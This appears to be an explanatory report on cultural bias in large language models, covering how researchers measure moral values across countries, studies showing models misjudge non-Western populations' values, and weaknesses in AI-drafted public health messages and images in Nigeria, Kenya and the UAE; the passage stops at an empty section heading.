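# Cultural bias in AI-written health messages, content moderation and cross-cultural communication

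## What a culturally blind default is and how it can cause harm

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn to interpret and produce language from large amounts of text. Health agencies use them to draft public messages, online platforms use them to judge posts, and people ask them for advice about work, family and manners. LLM output reflects assumptions about what people value and what words mean, and those assumptions fit some societies better than others. Three invented cases illustrate the problem.

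A district health office uses a model to write a post about measles vaccination. The post is in good local language, describes the decision as the parents' own, and advises them to talk to their family doctor. Parents read it and do nothing. In this district, grandparents have a large say in such decisions, and nurses at a walk-in clinic give the injections.

A teenager greets a friend online with a word that people in their town use fondly but outsiders take for a slur. The platform uses a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to sort posts into categories such as hateful or acceptable. The classifier labels the greeting hateful, and the platform removes it.

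A 26-year-old woman asks a chatbot whether to take a job in another city against her parents' wishes. The chatbot replies that she is an adult and offers tips on setting boundaries. It doesn't mention what she owes her parents, which for her was the whole difficulty.

A default is what a system does when the user or operator says nothing about culture, country or audience. Every system needs one, because a post about vaccines, for example, has to give some reason for vaccinating. A default is culturally blind when it applies one society's values or meanings to everyone without signalling that it does so. If the chatbot had first asked how the woman's family makes such decisions, it would still have had a default, but not a blind one. Cultural bias is the broader term for systematically favouring some societies' assumptions, as opposed to making mistakes that affect users everywhere at random.

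The societies that such a tilt usually favours go by the acronym WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. People from these societies dominate psychology samples, and their writing dominates training text. They tend to put autonomy and personal choice first, while many other societies give more weight to communal obligation, duty and spiritual purity, as Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, summarise the psychological literature. An older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, gave a typical answer when Tlaie and de Frutos Lucas asked whether humans have the right to die on their own terms. It said yes, and cited personal autonomy. (They had asked for a confident reply, so the firmness of the answer proves little.)

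*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of a default. Four recent models rated how acceptable 150 everyday scenarios are, such as kissing or reading a newspaper in a given situation, for each of 90 named societies and then with no society named. In three models, the ratings with no society named were closest to the same model's ratings for the United States; in the fourth, the United States came second. These default ratings matched surveyed Americans' own answers less well, with the United States ranking between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies in closeness. Cultural prompting, which means telling a model which country or culture to answer for, changes the answers, but the differences between societies were still less than half as large in the models'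 ratings as in the survey.

### How researchers measure culture

Any such comparison has to specify whose culture it covers, but researchers rarely define culture. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 papers and found that none explicitly defined it. The papers relied on proxies, which are measurable features that stand in for culture. Of these papers, 37 used region, 35 used language and 17 used both. Tests of values usually use the nation as the proxy, because the large opinion surveys that supply the human answers report results by country.

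A national average hides differences within a country. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) compared moral values across 19 nations and found larger differences between religious groups than between nations. Political groups within one country also differ, which is why UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* calls "country as culture" an oversimplification. National averages also hide differences between generations and among migrants. Braithwaite and Resnicow, in *Ethnicity and Health*, note that Hispanic people in the United States differ in how far they have adopted the values of the host country, and that a message built on African heritage may appeal to African American teenagers but not to their elders. They call overlooking such variety "ethnic glossing".

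Test sets for LLMs have the same weakness. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a count in which 97.1 per cent of 105 cultural benchmarks focus on majority groups. A model could therefore score well on benchmarks for India or Nigeria and still work badly for most minorities there. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) reports that simulated members of a community vary less across demographic profiles than real subgroups do, so researchers cannot fill the gap by having a model simulate the missing people.

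Anthropologists would also object that statements of the form "people of type X believe Y" are thin descriptions, made from outside, a complaint that Adilazuarda and colleagues take up. A thick description includes people's own account of why they act as they do. Survey averages are thin, so a writer who has only the average knows that parents hesitate over a vaccine but not what would persuade them.

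### Moral foundations and the questionnaire behind the numbers

Much of the research on LLMs and values borrows its categories from moral foundations theory, which holds that people everywhere draw on a small set of moral concerns, called foundations, and that cultures build different moralities from them. The current version of the theory has six foundations. Atari and colleagues measure them with the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2), which has six statements for each foundation, 36 in all. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well), and their score for a foundation is the average of its six ratings.

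| Foundation | Concern | A statement from the MFQ-2, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Sparing others emotional and physical damage | Everyone should comfort people in hardship |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | Equal incomes would mean fewer social problems |
| Proportionality | Reward according to merit or contribution | Harder workers should end up with more money |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's own group | Children should learn loyalty to their country |
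| Authority | Respect for legitimate authority and tradition | Obedience to parents is a virtue |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | Chastity is a virtue |

Comparing countries on these scores assumes that the questions measure the same thing in each country. If this assumption, which psychologists call measurement invariance, holds, two people who care equally about purity should give the same answers whether they live in Santiago or Cairo. Tests of the first version of the questionnaire, which treated fairness as a single foundation among five, have had mixed results. Doğruyol and colleagues, in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, found the five-part structure in 30 societies, but how strongly individual questions were related to the foundations differed between WEIRD and other societies. Iurino and Saucier, whom Atari and colleagues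 cite, studied 27 countries and concluded that the scores could not be meaningfully compared.

The MFQ-2 does better, with one exception. For each foundation, Atari and colleagues checked how often the baseline answer to a question (the answer expected at a given level of concern) shifted from nation to nation, and they accepted up to 25 per cent. Care came out at 5.3 per cent, loyalty passed narrowly at 24.6, and purity failed at 39.5. The most problematic purity item was the statement that the human body is like a temple. Purity and loyalty are also the foundations that people endorse more strongly in less WEIRD populations such as Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco, so the best-known contrast between WEIRD and other moralities rests on the two scales that are least comparable across nations.

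Some psychologists object to the test itself. In *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025), Kusano and colleagues argue that strict invariance is rarely appropriate for comparing cultures because it can hide meaningful differences. A reply, *The mismeasure of comparability*, agrees that invariance should not be a gatekeeper but questions their use of correlations between country scores and outside indices. While the dispute remains open, we can give some weight to a gap between a model and a population on care or proportionality, but not to a small gap on purity.

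The samples are another reason for caution. The main comparison included about 205 people from each nation, and the researchers concede that these people were "educated enough to complete the surveys online" (quoted in PsyPost, 2024). Even so, the categories capture real differences between models and people. Kirgis (2025) used an older set of foundations in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* and found that most models weigh care and fairness more heavily, and loyalty and authority less, than a national sample of US adults.

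### Language, facts and values

People often use "cultural bias" to cover misjudged values, weak command of a language and missing knowledge of local facts. The vaccine post could have all of these faults. In a low-resource language, i.e. one with little digital text or labelled data for training and testing AI, the model might translate "booster" with a word that readers know only from car repair. The advice to see a family doctor is factually wrong in a district where nurses vaccinate at a clinic. The appeal to free parental choice misjudges what counts as a good reason among people who decide as a family.

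*CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 375 papers by the ability each one targets. It distinguishes cultural knowledge, agreement with a culture's values, and command of its expected ways of speaking. Knowing which foods a kosher diet forbids is cultural knowledge, and the paper notes that a recipe can test it as well as a quiz question can, since a kosher dish with pork in it is wrong. Whether a model should urge a lapsed member of the community to keep the diet is a question of values, which knowing the forbidden foods doesn't answer.

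Fluency makes the other two faults harder to notice. Bagheri Nezhad (2026) concludes from over 50 papers, in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, that models that write many languages well still mishandle local norms and misread culturally specific names and things. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, found that multilingual models' judgments on personal and bioethical questions cluster around values typical of WEIRD countries. Eriksson and colleagues could compare Algeria and Saudi Arabia unusually cleanly because the survey had used the same Arabic questionnaire in both countries. None of their four models reproduced the difference between the two countries' norms, in English or in Arabic.

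These problems need different fixes. More text in a language helps with grammar, and an up-to-date list of clinics fixes the advice about doctors, but neither gives the model information about whose opinion the parents respect.

### From a skewed model to a harmed person

The argument that cultural bias causes harm has three steps, and each needs its own evidence, but people often infer harm directly from a survey score.

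The first link is a skew in the model. Researchers show it by asking the model and a sample of the people concerned the same questions and comparing the answers. This establishes a tendency under test conditions, but not how the model behaves in any particular task.

The second link is a wrong output in a task. A model that undervalues loyalty on a questionnaire may still write a sound leaflet about handwashing, where loyalty hardly matters, or the operator may have supplied enough information about the audience to override the default. Evidence for this link has to be actual drafts, moderation decisions or pieces of advice, judged against medical facts, the platform's rules or the ratings of in-culture raters (people from the audience concerned who judge an output by that audience's standards).

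Harm to a person is the third link, and it has the weakest evidence in the literature. A health officer may correct the draft before it goes out, and the woman with the job offer may ignore the answer and ask her aunt. To show harm, researchers have to track what people did or suffered afterwards and compare it with what would have happened otherwise. In 2024, Adilazuarda and colleagues found studies of LLM applications in particular cultural settings "conspicuously absent". They cite work in which users of chatbots without cultural awareness lost trust and sometimes gave up on the system, which is a real harm, though a modest one compared with a missed vaccination.

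Harm can also come from a wrong action or from an omission, which is harder to detect. Removing the teenager's comment was a wrong action, with a date and a victim who can appeal. Moderators call the removal or restriction of posts that the rules allow over-enforcement. Under-enforcement is the failure to remove posts that the rules forbid, such as the threat that stayed online, where its target went on reading it. The vaccine post also caused harm by omission. Nobody complains about a message that failed to persuade, and the parents who ignored it may not remember seeing it. Such harm can be seen only in a comparison, when a similar district with a better message vaccinates more children. Records of complaints and appeals will therefore understate it, probably by a wide margin.

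### Surface and deep adaptation

*Cultural sensitivity in public health* (Resnicow et al., 1999) describes two levels at which a health message can be adapted to its audience's culture. Surface structure consists of what an observer can see or hear, such as the people in the pictures, the language, music, food and clothing. Deep structure consists of the cultural, social, historical, environmental and psychological forces that shape the behaviour. Matching the surface structure makes an audience more willing to accept a message, and addressing the deep structure makes it matter to them. For the measles post, a surface adaptation would put local names and a local street in the picture. A deep adaptation would address the grandparents, give protection of the whole household as the reason, and come from the clinic's nurse if she is the person families trust.

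Surface changes are easier than deep ones, and projects often stop there. *Iterative Adaptation of a Maternal Nutrition Videos mHealth Intervention Across Countries* reports that a team moving videos from one country to another could change the food, climate and communities on screen, and that viewers liked the result. Adapting the videos to local family structures, economic realities and gender roles remained an ideal. An LLM makes it more tempting to stop at surface changes, because it can swap names, dishes and languages in seconds. Deeper changes are harder to specify. *Adapting evidence-informed complex population health interventions for new contexts*, a review of published guidance, found no document that described a specific method for telling surface changes from deep ones in practice.

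There is limited evidence that deep adaptation works better. Braithwaite and Resnicow, who favour it, describe a trial in which African American smokers received either a culturally sensitive video or a standard one made for European Americans. Quitting rates after six months hardly differed. In another trial, a tailored programme against drug use did no better than a generic one among Black and Latino youths after one year, but seemed to do better after two. These trials are decades old. *Cultural and Contextual Adaptation of Digital Health Interventions* points to emerging evidence of better health outcomes when programmes respond to their audience's culture and economic situation. The lack of a deep layer in an LLM's vaccine post is therefore a reason to suspect that the post is less persuasive, but doesn't prove it. Braithwaite and Resnicow suggest testing this by comparing two versions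 of a message that have the same scientific content and length and differ only in how they convey that content.

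## How language models misjudge the moral values of other societies

A health message can appeal to an audience's own reasons only if its writer knows them. To test whether LLMs know these reasons, researchers ask the models to estimate, for example, how the average person in Morocco would rate the statement that chastity is a virtue. A model with American defaults could still predict Moroccan answers well, as a Canadian anthropologist might without sharing the views. In most tests, though, the estimates are less accurate for non-Western societies. Studies disagree about how large the errors are, partly because they measure different things.

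### A comparison across 48 countries

Psychologists know that people misjudge the values of groups they don't belong to. Liberals and conservatives, for example, misjudge each other's values in predictable ways. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, by Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026, examines whether LLMs make the same kind of error.

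Dolan (2026) describes the method in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. The human scores came from 90,802 people in 48 countries who answered a questionnaire on the six moral foundations. The researchers weighted these answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They then asked several versions of OpenAI's GPT, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would answer each question on the same scale from 1 to 5. They repeated every request ten times. With the 36 statements of the MFQ-2, one full round produces 17,280 estimates (48 × 36 × 10), so the total of 103,680 equals six rounds. The team ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro, and Atari names both Llama and ChatGPT as systems that can reproduce the distortions.

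The GPT models overestimated the overall moral concern of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. "Moral concern" here means how strongly people endorse the statements. For Nigeria, for example, the models predicted milder agreement than Nigerians express.

The errors also differed by foundation. The models overestimated care and authority for Western nations. They underestimated equality and purity for most countries, especially in less Western regions. Across all six foundations, the estimates were furthest from the human scores in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. A map in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the same pattern for GPT-4o, which estimated the overall concern of Western nations more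 accurately than that of other nations.

The results for authority show why a model's default answers and its estimates of other people's answers need separate tests. Most of the models Kirgis tested gave authority less weight than Americans do when answering for themselves. But when Zewail and her co-authors asked models to estimate the answers of Western populations, the models gave authority too much weight. An operator who tried to correct the default by telling a model to "answer like an American" could therefore make it overstate the weight Americans give authority instead of understating it.

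Purity is harder for models to predict and for researchers to measure. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier survey work on 25 populations, in which authority, loyalty and purity varied most. A model that predicts roughly similar values everywhere will therefore make some of its largest errors on purity. Purity is also the only scale that failed the test of comparability between nations. This matters little when judging a model's estimates for a single country, since the model only has to predict how Egyptians, for example, answer the purity questions, however they understand them. It matters more for comparisons between countries, such as the conclusion that a model misjudges purity worse in Egypt than in Chile.

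The researchers also tested whether using English caused the errors by surveying 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries in local languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompting the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. The researchers then tested whether the errors depended on moral foundations theory by using Morality-as-Cooperation, a rival theory that derives morality from seven ways of cooperating, including family loyalty, reciprocity and bravery. Dolan reports that the models again made large errors for non-Western populations in this test, which used data from 63 countries in 29 languages.

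Part of the gap may arise because people in different countries use rating scales differently, with some avoiding the extremes, and neither check rules this out. If Nigerians choose "describes me extremely well" more readily than Canadians do, a model that doesn't account for this habit will underestimate Nigerians' scores on every foundation, even if it estimates their values fairly well. The same habit would raise scores on a second questionnaire and in a translated one. But it can't easily explain why the errors differ between foundations within one country, such as why the model overestimates authority and underestimates equality. The errors on individual foundations are therefore better evidence of misjudged values than the overall underestimate is.

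### What the distance score hides

The team combined a model's errors for a country into one number, the Euclidean distance. They subtracted the human score from the model's estimate for each foundation, squared the differences, added up the squares, and took the square root. This extends the straight-line distance between two points on a map to six dimensions. A distance of 0 means the model got all six averages right.

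The scores below are invented and describe no real country or model.

| Foundation | People surveyed | Model's estimate | Error | Error squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.2 | 4.3 | +0.1 | 0.01 |
| Equality | 3.6 | 3.0 | −0.6 | 0.36 |
| Proportionality | 3.9 | 3.8 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| Loyalty | 4.1 | 3.9 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| Authority | 4.0 | 4.1 | +0.1 | 0.01 |
| Purity | 4.0 | 3.2 | −0.8 | 0.64 |

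The squares add up to 1.07, so the distance is the square root of 1.07, or about 1.03. Nearly all of it comes from equality and purity, which contribute 1.00 of the 1.07.

Squaring removes the sign of each error, so models that err in opposite directions can have the same distance. A second model with the same errors in the opposite direction would estimate 4.1, 4.2, 4.0, 4.3, 3.9 and 4.8. Its distance would also be 1.03, but it would overestimate this population's moral concern by an average of 0.25 points, while the first model underestimates it by the same amount. A third model that was 0.42 points too high on every foundation would also have a distance of 1.03. Someone drafting a message for this population would need to know which of the three models they were using, because the first would probably leave out an appeal to purity that the audience would welcome, and the second might overemphasize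 purity.

A map of distances can therefore show where a model errs most, but not whether it overestimates or underestimates the moral concern of people there. Readers need the signed error for each moral foundation to tell which.

### Role-play and self-report

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) to six openly available models: a small and a large version each of Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen. Each model answered 50 times as someone from each of 19 countries, rather than estimating an average person's answers. He concludes that the models flatten moral differences and represent Western populations better than others.

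Münker's own tables only partly support the flattening, and they don't support the Western advantage. Averaged over the six models, the scores for the five African countries are slightly closer to the human scores (a difference of 1.42) than those for the five European countries (1.57), and Japan's are the furthest away (2.97). Münker describes the figures in the tables as mean absolute differences on a scale from 1 to 5, where no difference can exceed 4, but seven of them do. They may still rank countries correctly, but they can't be read as scale points.

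Llama 3.1 8B's answers were closest to Egypt's and furthest from Japan's, while Mistral 7B's were closest to Japan's and furthest from Egypt's. One would expect this reversal if each model gave much the same answers for every country, one model high and the other low. Each model would then match the countries whose people happened to answer that way, and a good fit for Egypt would be little evidence of what the model knows about Egypt.

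Münker also tested whether each model's answers differed between countries by more than chance. They did on only 2 of the 36 statements for Mistral 7B and 21 for Llama 3.1 8B, but on 34 for the small Qwen model. The Qwen result doesn't fit well with his summary that models often fail to tell cultures apart. However, with 50 answers per country, the test can detect even small differences, so Qwen may distinguish between countries and still understate how far apart they are. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people's answers. The large Mistral was much closer than the small one, but the small Llama and the small Qwen did better than their larger versions.

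Aksoy's *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) tested four models by having them give their own answers to moral questionnaires in eight languages, without naming a country. The answers varied substantially by language, which later researchers took as a sign that some models impose English-centred norms. This design can show whether a model's default answers change when a user writes in Arabic, but not whether the model knows what Egyptians think. Arabic speakers also live in many countries, so there is no single population to compare the model's Arabic answers with.

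Vicario and colleagues compared a multilingual model's moral judgments in several languages with the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The judgments varied with the language, but the variation didn't match the moral differences between countries. So if a chatbot answers differently in Arabic, a user can't conclude that it has adapted to Arab values.

### Compressed differences and high correlations

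Two studies from 2025 with the same lead author seem to contradict each other. Both use the World Values Survey, in which people in 55 countries rated how justifiable 19 behaviours are, from divorce to tax fraud, and a 2013 Pew Research Center survey on eight topics in 39 countries. Both convert the national averages to a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to +1 (always justifiable).

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi and colleagues found that models understate the moral differences between countries. A model got a higher acceptability score for a country and topic if it assigned a higher probability to a sentence such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" than to the same sentence with "never". On the World Values Survey topics, the average variance between countries was 0.075 among people and between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models.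 Measured by standard deviation, the models showed roughly a quarter to a half of the human differences. For sex before marriage, the most divisive topic, the variance was 0.219 among people and at most 0.014 in any model. The models also rated most behaviours as far more acceptable than people did.

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, tested more and newer models and reported correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. On the World Values Survey, GPT-3.5 reached 0.54, GPT-4o 0.50 and Google's small Gemma model 0.44, while GPT-2 Large, an early model, scored 0.01. Instruction tuning, which is extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, seemed to help in some cases, but Llama 3.3 70B stayed near zero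 despite having it.

Both findings can be true, and the simplest explanation is that the models differ. Every model in the compression study has fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. The small models tested in both studies agreed poorly with people in each.

The measures also differ, since a correlation ignores spread. In an invented example, people in four countries rate divorce at −0.8, −0.4, 0 and +0.4, and a model estimates their ratings at −0.1, 0, +0.1 and +0.2. The correlation is a perfect 1 because the order and relative gaps are right. But the model's estimates have only a quarter of the spread of the people's ratings, and they make people who strongly condemn divorce appear almost neutral.

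High correlations can also reflect differences between topics rather than between countries. People nearly everywhere condemn stealing more than divorce. A model that gave every country the world average for each topic would capture no cultural differences, but its correlation would still be clearly positive when researchers pool all countries and topics.

Some of the apparent progress comes from how researchers obtained the scores. The correlation study asked the OpenAI models directly for a number but compared probabilities for most others. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) applied both methods to 20 models, and the direct question gave the higher correlation every time, by about 0.10 on the World Values Survey and 0.17 on the Pew data. It reports a correlation of 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B with the probability method, against 0.04 in the earlier study. A gap that large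 for the same model on the same survey means that correlations are not comparable across papers. Both earlier studies also distorted the human survey scores by entering "don't know" and missing answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, which makes countries where many people didn't answer look stricter than they are.

*EvalMORAAL* also gives the best evidence that high overall correlations can coexist with a regional skew. Models were prompted to recall a country's norms on a topic, reason step by step, and then give a score. The overall correlation was 0.90 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.89 for GPT-4o. Averaged over models, however, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones, with low values in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. Zewail and her co-authors used different questions and a different measure, and found the largest model errors in two of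 these three regions. Together, the two results are stronger evidence than either alone, though both teams used some of the same models.

### Models released in 2026

Most of these results describe models that companies have since replaced. In the summer of 2026, *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 newer frontier models, according to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026). Condensed concepts' *Measuring the social, ethical, and political values of different AI models* explains the resulting map, on which one axis runs from traditional to secular values and the other from survival or communal values to self-expression. Most models landed on the self-expression side, far from most of the world's populations. The models were also far from one another. Even two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, R1 and the later V4 Flash, came out at opposite ends of the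 traditional–secular axis.

This test measured the models' own answers, so it updates the evidence on their defaults but not on their estimates of other societies' values. The closest evidence on estimates from recent models is Eriksson and colleagues' work on everyday norms, in which recent models also understated the differences between societies. This compression therefore isn't confined to tiny models from before 2025. It remains to be tested whether models from 2026 still make the specific errors on purity and equality.

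### Where the skew comes from

Atari suggests that these misjudgments probably come from cultural bias in the training data and from the way developers make models "appropriate as chatbots". There is better evidence for bias in the training data.

According to Dolan, a model trained on little text about a society fills the gap with patterns from its mostly Western training data, much as people with little contact with a group fall back on stereotypes. If so, the bias should be present before developers fine-tune the model, and there is some evidence that it is. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) examined an early model before extensive fine-tuning and safety layers and found that it could invert or overwrite values along predictable cultural lines, so later tuning can't be the only cause.

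Experiments that change a model's training text give more direct evidence. *EvalMORAAL* cites work by AlKhamissi and colleagues in which training on culturally targeted text improved a model's agreement with survey answers. It also cites Ramezani and Xu, who trained models further on survey data. This improved the models' estimates for different countries but worsened their estimates of English-speaking moral norms. These experiments show that training text affects the estimates, but they don't establish that a shortage of text explains why estimates are worse for Morocco than for Canada. A model may have been trained on plenty of text about Morocco written by outsiders. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, which covers 125 countries, notes that earlier work hasn't clearly separated scarce data from systematic misrepresentation.

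The idea that human feedback contributes to these misjudgments is mostly conjecture. After the initial training, developers have people compare a model's answers and then train the model towards the preferred ones. If the reviewers are mostly Western, the model may adopt their idea of a good answer. Safety tuning, which trains a model to avoid offensive or dangerous output, may also discourage it from generalising about nationalities. The model may then understate differences that surveys show, such as how much more Egyptians value chastity than Swedes do. To test either idea, researchers would have to put the same questions to one model before and after each stage of tuning. The correlation study found better agreement in many instruction-tuned models, which suggests that tuning may reduce the errors, but those models also differed in size, training text and scoring method.

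Models from China complicate both explanations. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave Chinese models the MFQ-2 and the World Values Survey and found that American values persist in them, so Western reviewers at Western companies can hardly be the whole cause. Training on the same English-language text as American models would explain the result, and so would training on those models' output. The two DeepSeek models on *The Economist*'s map suggest that a developer's choices can greatly change a model's position, whichever country it comes from. Outsiders struggle to find out which choices matter, because most Western companies disclose little about how they train their models.

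Zewail and her co-authors examined press freedom. Atari says that models may estimate values more accurately in countries with a freer press, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. A plausible reason is that people there publish more candid writing about their beliefs, and the models learn from it. But this is a correlation between countries, and the Netherlands and Sweden are also rich, highly educated and Western, any of which could produce the same pattern. Comparing countries with similar wealth and internet use but different press laws would be a better test.

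Münker adds that LLMs can't grasp moral intuitions that come from lived experience, because they have no bodies or social life. His data don't test this claim, and the claim can't explain the regional skew, since a model has no more lived experience of Canada than of Morocco.

### Samples, baselines and behaviour

Zewail and her co-authors recruited their main human sample online, so it probably contains too many educated and globally connected people. Weighting by age and sex does not correct for education or internet access. If educated, connected people hold more Western values than their neighbours, as they may, the models' error for the whole population could be larger than the study found.

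The study also compares the models' estimates only with survey answers, not with the guesses of the people who would otherwise do the job. A health officer from the capital may misjudge a rural district as badly as GPT-4o does, and Atari started from the premise that people are poor at this task. The results therefore show that the models are inaccurate, but not that they are worse than the outsiders they might replace.

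How much the errors matter depends on how people use the estimates. Some social scientists have proposed using LLMs in place of survey participants. The models' estimates would then be the survey results, so a wrong estimate for Indonesia, for example, would be a wrong result. In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) identify the Middle East as the region whose values the models stereotype most, which makes simulated surveys there especially risky.

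A model's ratings of a society's values are less closely linked to what it writes as a chatbot or drafting tool. It may rate family duty as important to Moroccan parents and still write to them about individual choice, because the request didn't call for that rating. The researchers warn that a mental health chatbot trained on Western norms might put personal boundaries above family loyalty when it advises someone from an East Asian culture. They present this as a risk and leave the effect on practical tasks to later work.

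*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) comes closer to such tasks. Wu and Piper collected the morals that people from 14 language and culture pairs drew from stories, and compared them with morals written by models, looking at both their meaning and the values they express. They also surveyed which morals people preferred. This kind of test examines what a model emphasises when it hasn't been asked about values.

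## AI-drafted public health messages: where they miss their audience

A request for a vaccination post seldom mentions values, but the finished post has to appeal to some. For the measles post in the invented district, a health officer writes a brief, turns it into a prompt, gets a draft and a picture from a model, and shows both to a colleague before parents see them. The model fills in whatever the officer leaves unspecified with its defaults, and the later stages may not catch any resulting errors.

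### Briefs and prompts

If a brief specifies only a post encouraging parents to vaccinate their children against measles, the model has to fill in who decides, what worries them and where children get their injections. Given the defaults described above, it will probably write for a mother or father who weighs up the facts and chooses.

Many families don't fit that picture. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied middle-school girls in Shanghai and Anhui province. (HPV, the human papillomavirus, causes almost all cervical cancers.) About one girl in twenty lived with grandparents or guardians because her parents had moved to another city for work. Somali American teenagers who need support turn mainly to family, friends, school and religious leaders, according to Simenec, Ibrahim and Ferguson (2026) in *Disseminating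 Health Prevention Programs Using AI-Crafted, Culturally Tailored Ads*. Distrust of cultural outsiders helps keep their community away from formal health care, so "ask your doctor" may be poor advice for them even where doctors are plentiful.

Researchers who test AI messages often supply knowledge of the audience in the prompt. Xia, Song and Zhu (2025), in *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, asked GPT-4 for persuasive HPV vaccine messages of up to 100 words. The prompt didn't mention China, where the readers lived, but each request specified and defined one of 17 factors drawn from interviews with young Chinese women about their vaccination decisions. Hussain, Schmälzle and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI and human-generated health messages in an Arabic cultural context*, gave GPT-4 cultural cues for a road safety campaign in the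 United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a native Arabic speaker reviewed the results. In both studies the model had help from people who knew the audience, so the results provide little evidence of what it would have written without that help.

### What the drafts add and leave out

Addie and McNealy (2025), in *AI-Driven Health Messaging and Epistemic Justice in the Global South*, compared 120 messages about vaccine hesitancy and maternal health in Nigeria and Kenya. Health ministries and other organisations produced 80 of them. The other 40 came from ChatGPT and S.A.R.A.H. (Smart AI Resource Assistant for Health), a prototype chatbot that the World Health Organization (WHO) launched in 2024. As *AI chatbots for promoting healthy habits* explains, the WHO built S.A.R.A.H. with the New Zealand company Soul Machines to test whether generative AI could promote health on a large scale. The chatbot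 has an animated face and converses in eight languages.

The AI messages contained more cultural references than the traditional, human-written campaigns, which mostly used clinical, Western medical language. They included local metaphors, farming analogies and appeals to the community, but these references were often shallow and sometimes wrong. Gavi's *Vaccines and motherhood* describes a post for young Kenyans that used local slang and the slogan "YOUNG, LIT, AND VAXXED!" to counter the fear that vaccination affects fertility. The slogan makes clear who the post is for, but it gives a woman who wants children no reason to stop worrying. The farming metaphors suit rural readers but can alienate people in cities, and a prompt that mentions only "Kenya" doesn't specify which group the message is for.

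The two AI systems had different weaknesses. S.A.R.A.H. wrote medically precise messages, but they were flat and formulaic. It often gave incomplete answers, and the researchers sometimes had to reset it. ChatGPT's messages were livelier, but some clashed with the audience's culture or came with unsuitable pictures.

The human-written campaigns were more accurate, but they relied on the authority of Western medicine and made little use of community knowledge or traditional health practices. Nearly all the messages, whether written by humans or AI, treated readers as passive recipients of expert advice. This might be a little surprising, since LLMs tend to stress personal choice when they answer moral questions. One explanation is that LLMs follow the conventions of health leaflets when asked to write one.

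In *Lessons from Nigeria and Kenya on Digital Colonialism in AI Health Messaging* (2025), Addie and McNealy compared messages from AI systems and health campaigns and found neither source superior. They describe a "dual shortfall" because neither produced messages that were both accurate and culturally resonant. Their comparative narrative analysis relies on their own reading of the texts, so it can identify a clumsy metaphor but can't measure how many Kenyans would mind it.

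Hussain and colleagues measured the tone of their road safety messages with software that scores how positive a text is. GPT-4's messages averaged 0.7, while the human ones averaged 0.04, which is close to neutral. One human message warned drivers that a split second could ruin their future, kill other people and devastate everyone who loves them. The researchers suggest that the positive tone of GPT-4's messages comes from filtered training text and from training on human feedback. The scores don't show whether a cheerful tone weakens a warning about texting while driving, and raters in the UAE thought the two sets of messages were about equally good.

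### Pictures

Some of the AI images in the Nigeria and Kenya study showed warped, distorted faces. Addie and McNealy call this a persistent problem with AI images of people of colour and attribute it to training data with too few diverse examples. They also question why the WHO gave S.A.R.A.H. the face of a white woman. People, not an image generator, designed that face, and a Nigerian mother would have seen it before reading any advice.

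Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education*, review 15 studies that directly tested AI-made medical images. One examined 240 photorealistic images of people from three generators and found that hands and group scenes were especially difficult to generate. In another, 85 per cent of 110 heart images contained incorrect text, which is a concern for anyone using AI to generate posters that include text. Newer generators make better images, but studies from 2026 still recommend that an expert check them.

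Image generators' trouble with group scenes can affect which kind of family a health message shows, as well as cause errors in anatomy. A picture that suited the measles district would show a grandmother, a mother, a child and the clinic nurse together, but a mother alone with a baby is easier to generate. An officer who discards the images with mangled hands could end up with the small Western family because that picture had no such errors.

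### Review before publication

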